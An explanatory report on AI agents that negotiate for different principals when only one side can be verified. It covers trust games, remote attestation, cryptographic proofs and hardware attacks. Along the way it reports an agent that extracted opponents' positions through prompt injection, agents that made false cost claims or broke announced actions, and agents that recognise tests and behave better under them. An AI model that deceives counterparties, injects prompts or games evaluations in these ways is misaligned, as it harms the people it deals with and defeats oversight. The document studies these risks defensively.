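# AI agents negotiating for different principals when only one side can be verified

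## What one-sided verification means in a negotiation

An AI agent negotiates when it trades offers with another party on behalf of a person or organisation and can bind them to the result. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to agree binding terms with suppliers at scale, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). If the supplier also uses an agent, one agent may be more open to inspection than the other. Verification is one-sided when one side can prove what program it runs, or point to a long record of bargains kept, and the other can only make claims about itself.

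Suppose a household wants a heat pump before winter, and its agent negotiates with an installation firm's agent. The firm's agent runs attested code, meaning that the household can obtain a signed statement, often from the hardware, that a particular program is running. The household's agent runs on a closed commercial service, and the firm can see only its messages. The firm's agent writes that the price cannot go below 9,000 because the equipment alone costs 7,500. It adds that the household's 3,000 deposit will be refunded automatically if no crew has arrived by 15 November. The household's agent replies that it has a rival quote of 8,400, and that if the firm insists on 9,000, the household will pay the remaining 6,000 within a week of installation.

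The household can check only one of these four statements, the refund rule, by reading it in the firm's program and confirming that this program is the one running. The attestation doesn't show whether the 7,500 is true, because a program can run exactly as published and still pass on a false figure. The firm can't check the rival quote or the promise to pay, and it will have fitted the pump before the 6,000 is due.

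If the roles are reversed, the household runs an open, attested agent that releases the balance, already set aside, once the pump is working, and the firm negotiates through the closed service. The firm can start work without worrying about being paid, but the household has to hand over 3,000 relying only on a statement in a chat. The pump and the price are the same, but the risk has moved from the firm to the household.

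The *verifiable side* is the agent, with its principal, whose relevant commitments or claims the other side can check, while those of the *unverifiable side* must be taken on trust. A side can be verifiable about one matter and not others. In the first version, the firm is verifiable only about the refund, so a household that took the attestation as a general certificate of honesty would be making a mistake about the 7,500.

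### The terms

A *principal* is the person or organisation for whom an agent negotiates, and the *agent* is the program that does the negotiating. An agent must put its principal's interests first, according to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), so two agents should cooperate only where both principals gain. An agent may still fail to serve its principal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, concludes that closing a deal is no longer the difficulty as these systems enter procurement, so the practical test is whether the principal would have authorised it.

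A *commitment* is a restriction on one's own later actions that one cannot drop at will. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives an example in which an agent books a trip through a gate that accepts a booking only if a proof comes with it. The proof must show, among other things, that total spending stays at or below 2,000. If the proof fails, nothing runs and the agent receives the reason. The agent therefore cannot book a better hotel for 2,300, even if its preferences change.

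*Private information* is information that only one side knows, such as the firm's true equipment cost or the household's *reservation price*, the worst price it would accept. Such information can leak. PYMNTS reports that in a competition that produced more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, one high-performing agent got opponents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection, which means sending them text that they mistook for instructions.

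A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the pump is already installed and nobody can make the household pay, the household's best response, counting only money, is to keep the 6,000. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Two scheduling agents that each expect the other to dial in at ten are in equilibrium, because neither gains by dialling in at eleven while the other still dials in at ten. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, as the game below shows.

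### Claims and promises

Of the four statements in the heat-pump negotiation, two are claims and two are promises. The claims, about the equipment cost and the rival quote, are true or false when the agent makes them. Whether the parties keep their promises of a refund and a payment depends on what they do later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of the field, draws the same distinction between information problems and commitment problems. It cites a prominent argument from political science that rational parties fail to cooperate only because of one or the other.

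Unverifiable claims can prevent a deal even when nobody has to promise anything. Suppose a factory's agent wants a spare part worth 100 to the factory. The seller's cost is equally likely to be 40 or 80, and only the seller knows which. The part and the money change hands immediately, the factory makes one final offer, and the seller accepts any price that covers its cost. An offer of 80 always succeeds and leaves the factory 20. An offer of 40 leaves it 60 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of 30. So the factory offers 40, and half the time a trade that would have created 20 of value does not happen.

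A seller with a high cost can say so, but a seller with a low cost would send the same message, since selling at 80 would earn it a profit of 40. Game theorists call a message that is free to send and binds nobody *cheap talk*. Here the factory does best to ignore it. If the factory could check the seller's stated cost, the trade would go through.

Economists have known since Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 work that private information of this kind can make it impossible to guarantee efficient trade between a buyer and a seller. The loss arises because each side has reason to hide information, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that general progress in AI may not remove it by default. Current agents also don't reliably volunteer the truth. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a transcript of a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller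 in which one agent made a false cost claim. The proposed deal gave that agent a positive gain, but its public message claimed the opposite.

Promises fail for a different reason, and they can fail even when both sides know all the facts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Both know all the payoffs, so there is no hidden fact to check. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that it would help if one player could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. Ordinary commerce has many smaller cases, such as a buyer who may not pay or a seller who may ship faulty goods or none. Credit cards and consumer-protection law exist partly to deal with these risks.

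In practice the two problems overlap, and a remedy for one can substitute for a remedy for the other. If the installation firm is bound to replace any pump that fails within five years, the household has less need to check the claim that the pump is sound. Checking a claim can likewise help with a promise, because most promises contain a claim. An agent that promises to look at the offer again on Tuesday also implies that it will still be running then. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that fail because the agent lacks the memory or the tools to keep them. A penalty for breaking such a promise won't help, because the agent is already unable to keep it when it makes it, so the remedy is to check the claim of ability first.

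A principal may sincerely promise to deal fairly, but its agent works out at run time what that requires. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, calls this the specification-execution gap. Verifying one side therefore requires examining the agent's program as well as the principal's reputation.

### The trust game

The standard model of the promise problem is a *trust game*, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who could then cheat. The version used from here on comes from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023). Alice has $100,000 in savings in an account that pays no interest, and a company offers an AI to manage the money. If Alice hands it over and the AI cooperates, the venture makes a profit of $50,000, which she and the company split. But the company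 may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off both the savings and the profit. Alice then loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. If she declines the offer, neither gains or loses anything.

| Alice's payoff, company's payoff | The AI cooperates | The AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hands over 100 | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Alice can't check anything. Let *q* be the probability that she hands over the money and *p* the probability that the AI cheats. The company expects 150*q* from cheating and 25*q* from cooperating. So if there is any chance that Alice hands over the money, the company does best when the AI always cheats. Alice expects 25(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 25 − 125*p* from handing over the money, which is positive only if *p* is below one in five. If the AI always cheats, she would lose 100, so she walks away.

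Alice never trusts the company in equilibrium. If she trusted it with any positive probability *q*, the company would always cheat, and she would then do better never to trust it. When she never trusts it, the company's plan doesn't affect anyone's payoff, and any probability of cheating of at least one in five gives an equilibrium. In all these equilibria, Alice's savings stay idle, the company gets no business, and nobody makes the profit of 50.

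The company is also worse off, since it would earn 25 if it could bind itself but earns nothing because it can't. A party might therefore want others to verify it, and might even pay for them to do so. Verifying Alice instead wouldn't help. Even if the company could read her mind perfectly, the outcome would be the same, because she has no later move in which to cheat. Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting Alice pay to inspect the AI can restore the trade, although the equilibrium in which she walks away also remains.

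A promise from the company to behave changes nothing in the table, because a cheating company would make the same promise. The evidence so far gives little reason to hope that AI agents, trained on a great deal of human writing about honesty, will keep their word more often than their payoffs give them reason to. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six classic one-shot games. Each model read the full rules and a list of publicly announced actions, including its own, and then privately chose what to do. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of those departures served the model's own payoff.

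The figure is above the 20% cheating that Alice can tolerate, but it does not measure cheating in her sense. In two of the six games, no departure that benefits the agent leaves the group worse off. If someone else has already volunteered for a chore, for example, a second volunteer can stay at home without harming the group. The experimenters also assigned the announcements, so no model was breaking a promise it had made itself. Shi and colleagues argue that models which abandon assigned promises would likely abandon their own too. That seems plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and an agent might be more likely to keep a promise it wrote. The result does undermine the assumption that an agent will keep to an announcement when nothing enforces it.

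Human traders can often rely on promises because they will meet again and others will hear if they break their word. This works less well for AI agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* notes that someone can start an agent and shut it down at will, so it may never have the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs.

### Who can be verified, and who performs later

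In the trust game, the company performs later, so it is the party worth checking. In real negotiations, the party that performs later is not always the one that can be verified. The table sorts negotiations by which side the other can verify and which side must still act after the other has committed.

| | The supplier performs later | The buyer performs later |
|---|---|---|
| **The supplier can be verified** | *Procurement.* A household pays a deposit for a heat pump. The firm's attested program must refund it if no crew arrives by the agreed date. | *Bargaining.* A parts maker proves its costs, gets a fair price and ships at once. The buyer's closed agent has promised payment in 30 days. |
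| **The buyer can be verified** | *Scheduling.* A clinic proves that its scanner is broken and gets the first free slot. The repair firm's closed agent promises Tuesday at eight, and the clinic cancels its patients. | *Procurement.* A factory takes delivery first. Its attested payment program releases the money when the goods pass inspection. |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, the side that can be verified is the one that could still cheat. In the other two, the verifiable side has nearly finished its part. Verification can settle a claim there, which may be very useful. The parts maker got its price and the clinic got its slot, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists misreported priority for a shared resource among the deceptions to expect from agents. But being verifiable does not protect either of them afterward, so the parts maker may still go unpaid and the clinic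 may have an empty waiting room and no technician.

### Project Deal: agents on both sides

AI agents have already bargained with each other on behalf of real people over real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade their belongings for *Project Deal* (published April 2026). Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, each agent got a budget of $100, and the agents then haggled in a Slack channel without human intervention. In the run whose deals were carried out, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

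Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Items that sold through Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other went for $3.64 more on average through Opus. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Across all 782 transactions, comparing each item with itself, Opus earned sellers an estimated $2.68 more per item and saved buyers an estimated $2.45. The median price was $12.

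Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Much of that $5.55 gap probably reflects which goods happened to change hands, since the like-for-like estimate of the effect of the buyer's model is only $2.45. Anthropic acknowledges that the like-for-like estimates may also overstate what Opus gained by haggling, because the agents chose their own trades and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

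The people with the weaker agent did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Project Deal* tested unequal skill but not unequal verification. Anthropic varied the model behind each agent and gave neither side an extra means of checking the other. The promise problem hardly arose, because the company had committed to making the exchanges happen and the traders were colleagues who met in person to hand over the goods. Some claims did go unchecked. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place,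 a detail that Anthropic attributes to the model playing a human. The two agents still reached a deal, and the false claim did no harm in this case.

A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees in six offices trade books through Claude agents, then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their own principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of a principal's private information therefore never reaches the agent that is supposed to act on it, and inspecting the other side will not supply it.

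## Find out what has actually been verified

A firm that advertises a "verified agent" may mean that a registry confirmed its company name, that its program matches a published build, or that its agent passed some tests. The buyer may need to know something for which the firm has no evidence. It helps to replace the word "verified" with a claim that could turn out to be false. The household buying a heat pump could use "If no crew has arrived by 15 November, the firm's program will send back our 3,000." The household can then ask four questions about that claim.

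1. Which of the propositions in the table below must hold for the sentence to be true?
2. Who produced the evidence for each, and could that party see what it vouches for?
3. When did they produce it, and what could have changed since?
4. What can the firm still alter without spoiling the evidence?

| Proposition | Evidence a party can offer | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who the principal is | A certificate from a registry or another trusted issuer | Whether this agent may act for that principal |
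| What the agent may agree to | A signed record of delegated authority, with limits and an expiry date | Whether the principal has since revoked it or used up the limit, and whether it will perform |
| Which program runs | Remote attestation, compared with a published build | Instructions, tools and data that the program loads later |
| That it ran unaltered | Attestation, a cryptographic proof, re-execution by others, or a notarised transcript | Attacks on the hardware, and outputs that the operator chose not to send |
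| That its inputs are true | Data signed at the source, or a notarised record of what a website returned | Whether the source was right |
| How it behaves in tests | Results of simulated deals | Situations outside the tests, and whether the agent recognised them as tests |
| How it behaved before | Records of completed deals | Whether the same program and owner stand behind the next deal, and which deals the record omits |

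The refund depends on which program runs, whether it runs unaltered, and whether it has true information about a crew having come. It doesn't depend on how politely or honestly the agent haggles. Checking the firm's past reviews is less useful to a household here.

### Identity and authority

TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections, proves a little about identity by tying a cryptographic key to a domain name. But Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *InterSAGE* that it doesn't establish who built the agent at that address, what code it runs or who authorised it. Agents can also publish descriptions of their own skills, but these prove nothing if nobody else has signed them.

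*InterSAGE* proposes an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An attacker who took over the operator's servers could not pass off different code as the developer's. So far this is only a design, and Zou and colleagues leave performance measurements and deployment experience to later work.

Knowing who the principal is doesn't show that the agent has authority to bind them. That takes a credential for delegated authority. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe one in detail in *Provable Authority*. They work for ChainIT, the company behind the system, so their paper is a vendor's account. The record in their protocol lists the principal, the agent, the permitted purpose and counterparties, the limits per deal and in total, and the grant's start and end dates. It also states when a human must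 approve, whether the agent may delegate further, and what would revoke the grant. An agent's signature on a deal can be valid even if the deal breaks every one of these terms.

A spending limit can fail even when every supplier checks it. Suppose a factory's agent may spend 10,000 in total and is negotiating with two suppliers at once, for 6,000 each. Each supplier looks up the record, finds that 6,000 is within the limit, and signs, so the factory owes 12,000. Blackburn and colleagues deal with this by reserving the amount before the agent may commit, so the second supplier's check would fail. They also tie each approval to a fingerprint of the exact transaction, so that changing the price or the bank account afterwards voids it. A supplier should check the agent's authority against the exact terms at the moment of signing, rather than rely on a check made when it first took on the customer.

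Many counterparties will have no such credential. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of commerce between agents, reports that payment protocols were at very different stages in early 2026. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, was already live. The Agent Payments Protocol had no widely adopted reference implementation, and two Ethereum standards for agents were still drafts. Without a credential to check, the supplier can ask the principal to confirm the deal through a channel the supplier already knows, such as the company's main telephone number.

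### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation provides evidence about which program is running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including software the machine's operator controls. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processors that run large models. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations had this kind of technology in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

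For the household and the installation firm, attestation works like this:

1. **Measurement.** When the firm's virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a *hash* of its initial contents. A hash is a short string that works as a fingerprint: changing one character of the program changes the hash.
2. **Challenge.** The household's agent sends a random number that it has never used before. A report from last month can't contain this number, so the firm can't reuse one from a time when it ran a different program.
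3. **Signature.** The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number, using a key that only a genuine chip should hold. The household checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and looks at the firmware version and patch level.
4. **Comparison.** The household, or an auditor it trusts, builds the program from the firm's published source code and works out what the measurement ought to be. For AMD servers there is an open-source tool for this, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists. If the two values match, the published program is the one that started.
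5. **Binding.** The household confirms that the machine it has just checked is also the machine at the other end of its connection.

The comparison requires published source code that others can build into an identical program. Without such code, a valid report shows only that the same unknown program starts each time.

Tying an attestation to an encrypted connection has turned out to be difficult. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his collaborators tested seven ways of doing it. None prevented an attack in which a client checks a legitimate server and then sends its data to a malicious one. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. In a negotiation, it would help if the attested program signed the final offer with a key created inside the protected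 machine and covered by the attestation report. As long as the key stayed inside, the household would have evidence that the program had signed the offer, whichever route the messages took.

### A seller's agent with private instructions

Suppose the firm does all this properly. Its published program contains the refund rule and passes customers' messages to a language model inside the same protected machine. The program also loads a text file of the owner's instructions at start-up. The measurement covers the program and the model but not the file, because the firm wants to change its sales policy without publishing a new build every week. In the file, the owner instructs the model to open at 9,800, never to go below 8,300, to describe 9,000 as the lowest possible price, and to give the equipment cost as 7,500 when it is actually 6,100.

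The attestation is genuine and every check succeeds. The household then receives four messages, and the attestation supports them to very different degrees.

| The firm's agent writes | What the household may infer |
|---|---|
| "Your deposit comes back automatically if no crew has arrived by 15 November." | The program contains this rule and no instruction in the file can change it. Whether the rule gets the right facts is a separate matter. |
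| "We can't go below 9,000." | Only that the agent sent this message. |
| "The equipment costs us 7,500." | Only that the agent sent this message. |
| "We'll also take off 500 if the pump is too noisy." | The agent made an offer. The program contains no rule that would carry it out. |

Text in the file can't change the refund rule, because the rule is ordinary code that never uses the language model. If the program had used the model to decide each refund, one line in the file could have cancelled the promise. So the household should ask whether the rule is in the program and whether any text the owner adds could change what it does.

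Even the refund depends on the firm's scheduling system, which records whether a crew has arrived and is outside the measured program. A dispatcher could prevent the refund by marking a missed visit as complete, and the program would still run exactly as published. The household could ask for a different input, such as a one-time code that it gives to the crew at the door. The firm might object that a dishonest household could withhold the code, so the two would have to agree on a fallback, such as a dated photograph.

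This kind of gap is common in agents. Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the others, and list memory services, tool interfaces and channels between agents among the parts that may lie outside the boundary.

If the firm published its instructions, it would reveal that it would accept 8,300, which it has a legitimate reason to keep private. It could instead include a hash of the instruction file in the signed report. The household still couldn't read the file, but it would know if the firm changed it during the negotiation, and an auditor could later check the file against the hash.

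### Proofs of computation and re-execution

A *succinct cryptographic proof* is one way for the household to check a computation without relying on secure hardware or repeating the work. The firm runs a program and produces a short string along with the output. The string passes a mathematical test only if the output follows from the program and its inputs, apart from a negligible chance of error. The proof can keep some of the inputs secret, so in principle the firm could prove that its agent followed a particular file of instructions without showing the file to anyone.

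This requires too much computation for large models. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead at between 100 and 10,000 times the original computation. It reports a proving time of about 15 seconds per output for LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters. Modern language models are roughly a million times larger, and even optimised proof systems had only handled networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

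In a negotiation with twenty replies of two seconds each, the model runs for 40 seconds in all. If proving took 100 times as long as running the model, the proofs would take more than an hour. At 10,000 times as long, they would take more than four and a half days. These figures assume that the overhead would be no worse for a model large enough to negotiate. The same technique is far more practical for a refund rule or a spending cap, because the computation is tiny.

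In *re-execution*, several parties run the same computation and compare results. With seven parties, this takes seven times as much computing, and the result is reliable as long as most of them are honest. Another version accepts the first result unless somebody challenges it. If nobody does, this takes little more computing than a single run, but somebody has to watch for wrong results, and the parties need a way to resolve disputes.

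Both versions need a program that gives the same output every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even without that randomness, small differences in arithmetic between chips can change the output. The checkers also need the model and the full prompt, so the firm would have to show its sales instructions to every checker.

Like an attestation, even a perfect proof would leave the household with no reason to believe the 7,500.

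### Agents that call a model through an API

Many agents don't run their own model. The operator runs a fairly small program that assembles a prompt, sends it to a model provider through an API (an interface programs use to exchange requests and replies), and acts on what comes back. The operator can change the prompt, edit the model's reply or write a different one. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

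They find none of the methods above sufficient for this kind of agent. Secure hardware could protect the operator's small program, but the model runs on the provider's computers, and attesting it there would require the provider to change how it serves its models. Cryptographic proofs and re-execution both take too much computation for the model, and re-execution also doesn't work when outputs vary. Their framework therefore lets an agent use a different method for each component. A published identity document lists the components and how to check each one.

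For components behind an API, they recommend two methods. One is a proxy inside secure hardware that relays the messages and attests to them. It added roughly 1% to 20% to response times, but the messages pass through it unencrypted, so it suits public data such as market prices. The other is a *Web Proof*, in which a notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the operator and the provider. Neither the operator nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and only the operator can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the operator can later reveal selected parts.

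Web Proofs are slower but usable. A direct reply from Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds. The first notarised reply took about 2.5 seconds and the 32nd about 6.6, because each request includes the whole conversation so far. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that used the proxy for market data and Web Proofs for the model's decisions. Its authenticated decisions took 5.8 seconds on average.

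A Web Proof shows a household facing such an agent that the provider's server returned a particular text. But the operator may hide its prompt as proprietary, in which case the household knows which model wrote the text but not what the operator told it to write. The proof also depends on both the notary and the provider behaving correctly.

The operator can also choose among genuine replies. Suppose the model invents a competing offer in one of every twenty attempts, on average, and otherwise refuses. If the operator asks 50 times, the chance of at least one invented offer is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The operator can then send that reply with a valid proof and discard the rest. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent such selection or the reuse of old proofs. The household could ask the operator to include a fresh random number in the visible part of each prompt,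 which would rule out old replies but not repeated attempts.

### Programs swapped after inspection

A launch measurement describes only the code loaded at launch. A program that can download new code can behave differently an hour later with the same measurement, so an inspector should look for any place where the code loads more code. The firm might also send some customers to the inspected machine and others to a different one. Repeating the challenge just before committing makes such a switch harder, if the binding works.

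Even perfect binding cannot guarantee that a firm will keep a promise that falls due later. An attestation in October shows only that the refund program was running in October. Grigor and colleagues explicitly do not guarantee that a host will deliver any output, and the same limit applies here because the firm can switch the machine off on 14 November. Doing so would defeat the refund rule unless someone else holds the deposit or can make the firm pay.

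### Attacks on secure hardware

Attestation also assumes that whoever controls the machine can't forge its reports. Researchers showed several times in 2025 and 2026 that this assumption can fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers used TEE.fail to produce a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also undermines attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on the same protected virtual machines.

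In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* (2026) that a device built from $159 of parts could interfere with protected machines on current Intel and AMD servers. An attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device. On Intel TDX, a rogue machine could then obtain a validly signed report with the measurement of a trusted program. Earlier attacks on this type of memory could only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The household's comparison with the published build would not detect such a forgery, because the values would match.

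Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) presents one that lets whoever controls an AMD server's underlying software forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates another that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan generation of servers.

The manufacturers have mostly replied that they don't promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigations. The Hacker News (2025) reported similar answers from Intel, AMD and Arm about Battering RAM. AMD has made at least one exception, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which offers updates against a different physical attack as an extra layer of defence but still places that attack outside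 AMD's threat model.

These exclusions matter more in a negotiation than in ordinary cloud computing. A company that rents a protected server mainly worries about the cloud provider and its staff. The household worries about the installation firm, which has full physical access to the server if it keeps it in its own office. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. An agent that runs in the data centre of a large cloud provider with no connection to the firm therefore deserves more trust than one in the firm's office. The household needs separate evidence of the server's location, since standard attestation covers only the software.

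How much this matters depends on the stakes. A local installer seems unlikely to tamper with a server to keep one deposit of 3,000 when it could just mark the crew as arrived. A marketplace whose agents handle thousands of deposits has more to gain, because one forged identity could work for all of them.

### Known weights and unknown behaviour

Even if the hardware is sound, the measurement covers everything, and the household has a copy of the model's *weights* (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds), the household can't tell from them what the model will do in a negotiation. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), older software such as a bot that follows fixed rules can be formally checked against its specification, but a language model with 13 billion parameters can't, at least with current proof systems.

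With the weights, the household can run the model, but only on the messages it thinks to try. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words, and the reply may also depend on the owner's private instructions. This is a strong reason to put important promises into short pieces of ordinary code, where a reader can check every case, and to test the rest.

Tests provide statistical evidence. Suppose a tester runs 100 simulated deals and the agent cheats in none of them. If the tests are independent and resemble real deals, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent cheats in at most about 3% of such deals. An agent that cheated 3% of the time would have just under a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing all 100 without cheating. In the trust game, Alice could tolerate cheating in up to 20% of cases, so this result would be good enough for her.

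The calculation fails if the agent can recognise a test. Frontier models can often tell artificial scenarios from real use, and some write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. Let *r* be the probability that the agent recognises a test, and suppose it always behaves well when it does. If it cheats in a fraction *p* of the deals it does not recognise as tests, it will cheat in only (1 − *r*)*p* of the tests. After 100 clean tests, the tester can conclude only that *p* is at most 0.03/(1 − *r*).

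| Share of tests the agent recognises | Highest cheating rate consistent with 100 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 100% | No limit |

So Alice can rely on the 100 tests only if the agent recognises fewer than 85% of them, and she usually won't know how many it recognises. More tests help if recognition is partly a matter of luck, but not if every test contains the same giveaway, such as a scripted opening message or a buyer with no payment details.

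Money is the hardest part of a real deal to simulate. In the trust game, the AI can cheat only after Alice has handed over her savings, so a simulation that stops at the agreement ends before cheating becomes profitable. A better test includes some small real purchases, made through the normal sales channel by buyers the firm has no reason to suspect. If the agent cheats more often in those than in the simulated deals, the simulations understated its cheating. The tester should also record the hashes of the program and the instruction file each time, and the household should compare them with the values on the day it buys. Otherwise the firm could load one file for testers and another for customers, and the model wouldn't need to recognise a test.

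## Decide whether one-sided checking will help, and whom

In the trust game, Alice walks away because she can't tell whether the company's AI will cheat. Now suppose the company shares enough source code for a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out, which would cost Alice $7,000. If she paid for this test every time, she would never lose her savings. But a company that expects her to test every time will never cheat, so she would be spending $7,000 only to confirm that the AI is honest. She would be tempted to stop testing, which would make cheating profitable again.

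Kovařík and colleagues calculated where these temptations balance. They also found games in which the ability to check helps only one side or hurts both, so it is worth working out who would benefit before paying for a check or offering to have an agent checked.

### The model

The model takes any two-player game and gives one player, the checker, an extra option. The checker can give up *c* of its payoff to learn which action the verifiable side will take, and then play its best response. Kovařík and colleagues call this *simulation*. The verifiable side knows the option exists but not whether the checker has used it.

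They assume that a check is always right and reveals the exact action, even when the verifiable side picks it at random. They also assume that the AI either doesn't learn that someone is checking it or can't react. This second condition may be the hardest to meet. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode.

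*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each player can switch to any action without changing what the other observes, the equilibria in which nobody randomises have the same outcomes as in the original game, where nobody can check anything. An unverifiable side can always switch unnoticed, so one-sided checking can change these outcomes only if the verifiable side cannot do the same, for example by supplying fake code or swapping the program after inspection.

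### What a check is worth

The value of checking is what the checker would expect to earn if it always knew the other side's action and responded to it, minus what it would expect to earn from its best single plan without knowing that action.

Let *p* be the probability that the company's AI cheats, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. If Alice knew what the AI would do, she would hand over her money only when it was going to cooperate, and she would expect 25(1 − *p*). Without that knowledge, she still does best to hand it over as long as *p* is at most one in five, and expects 25 − 125*p*. The check is then worth

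25(1 − *p*) − (25 − 125*p*) = 100*p*.

If *p* is below one in five, the check saves her 100 whenever the AI would have cheated. If *p* is above one in five, she would have walked away without the check, so it helps her only when the AI is honest and is worth 25(1 − *p*). Its value peaks at 20 when *p* is exactly one in five, where she would otherwise have no preference between trusting the AI and walking away.

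Alice should always pay for the check if it is worth more than *c* and never if it is worth less. Unless it is worth exactly *c*, she has no reason to check only some of the time.

### Solving the trust game when a check costs 7

Any equilibrium with trade must have Alice checking some of the time. If she always checked, the company would always cooperate and the checks would be worthless. If she never checked, the company would cheat whenever she trusted it. So the value of checking must equal 7. Setting 100*p* = 7 gives *p* = 0.07, and the company cheats 7% of the time. (The value also equals 7 when *p* is 72%, but Alice would then never trust the company without checking, so cheating would never pay and the company would have no reason to cheat that often.)

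The company must also be indifferent between cheating and cooperating, or it would not mix them. If it cooperates, it earns 25 whether or not Alice checks. If it cheats, it earns 150 when she trusts it blindly and nothing when she checks. Let *s* be the probability that she checks. Then 150(1 − *s*) = 25, so *s* = 5/6.

Alice expects 16.25 whether she trusts blindly (25 − 125 × 0.07) or checks (25 × 0.93 − 7). The company expects 25, and both were getting nothing before. The company robs Alice only when it cheats and she has skipped the check, which happens in about 1.2% of cases.

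Together they expect 41.25 of the 50 that an honest venture would produce. Of the missing 8.75, about 5.8 is spent on checks and 2.9 is lost when a check reveals cheating and Alice calls off the deal.

The equilibrium without trade still exists. If the company cheats at least 72% of the time, a check is worth no more than 7, so Alice can walk away without paying for one. Being able to check makes the trade possible, but Alice still needs some reason to think the company is probably honest.

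In theory the company could remove this obstacle by paying Alice slightly more than the check costs. She would then always check, and the company would always cooperate. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice would be tempted to check carelessly and keep part of the money.

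### Cheaper checks mean less cheating, not more checking

The same calculation works for other costs.

| Cost of a check | How often the company cheats | How often Alice checks | Alice expects | The company expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
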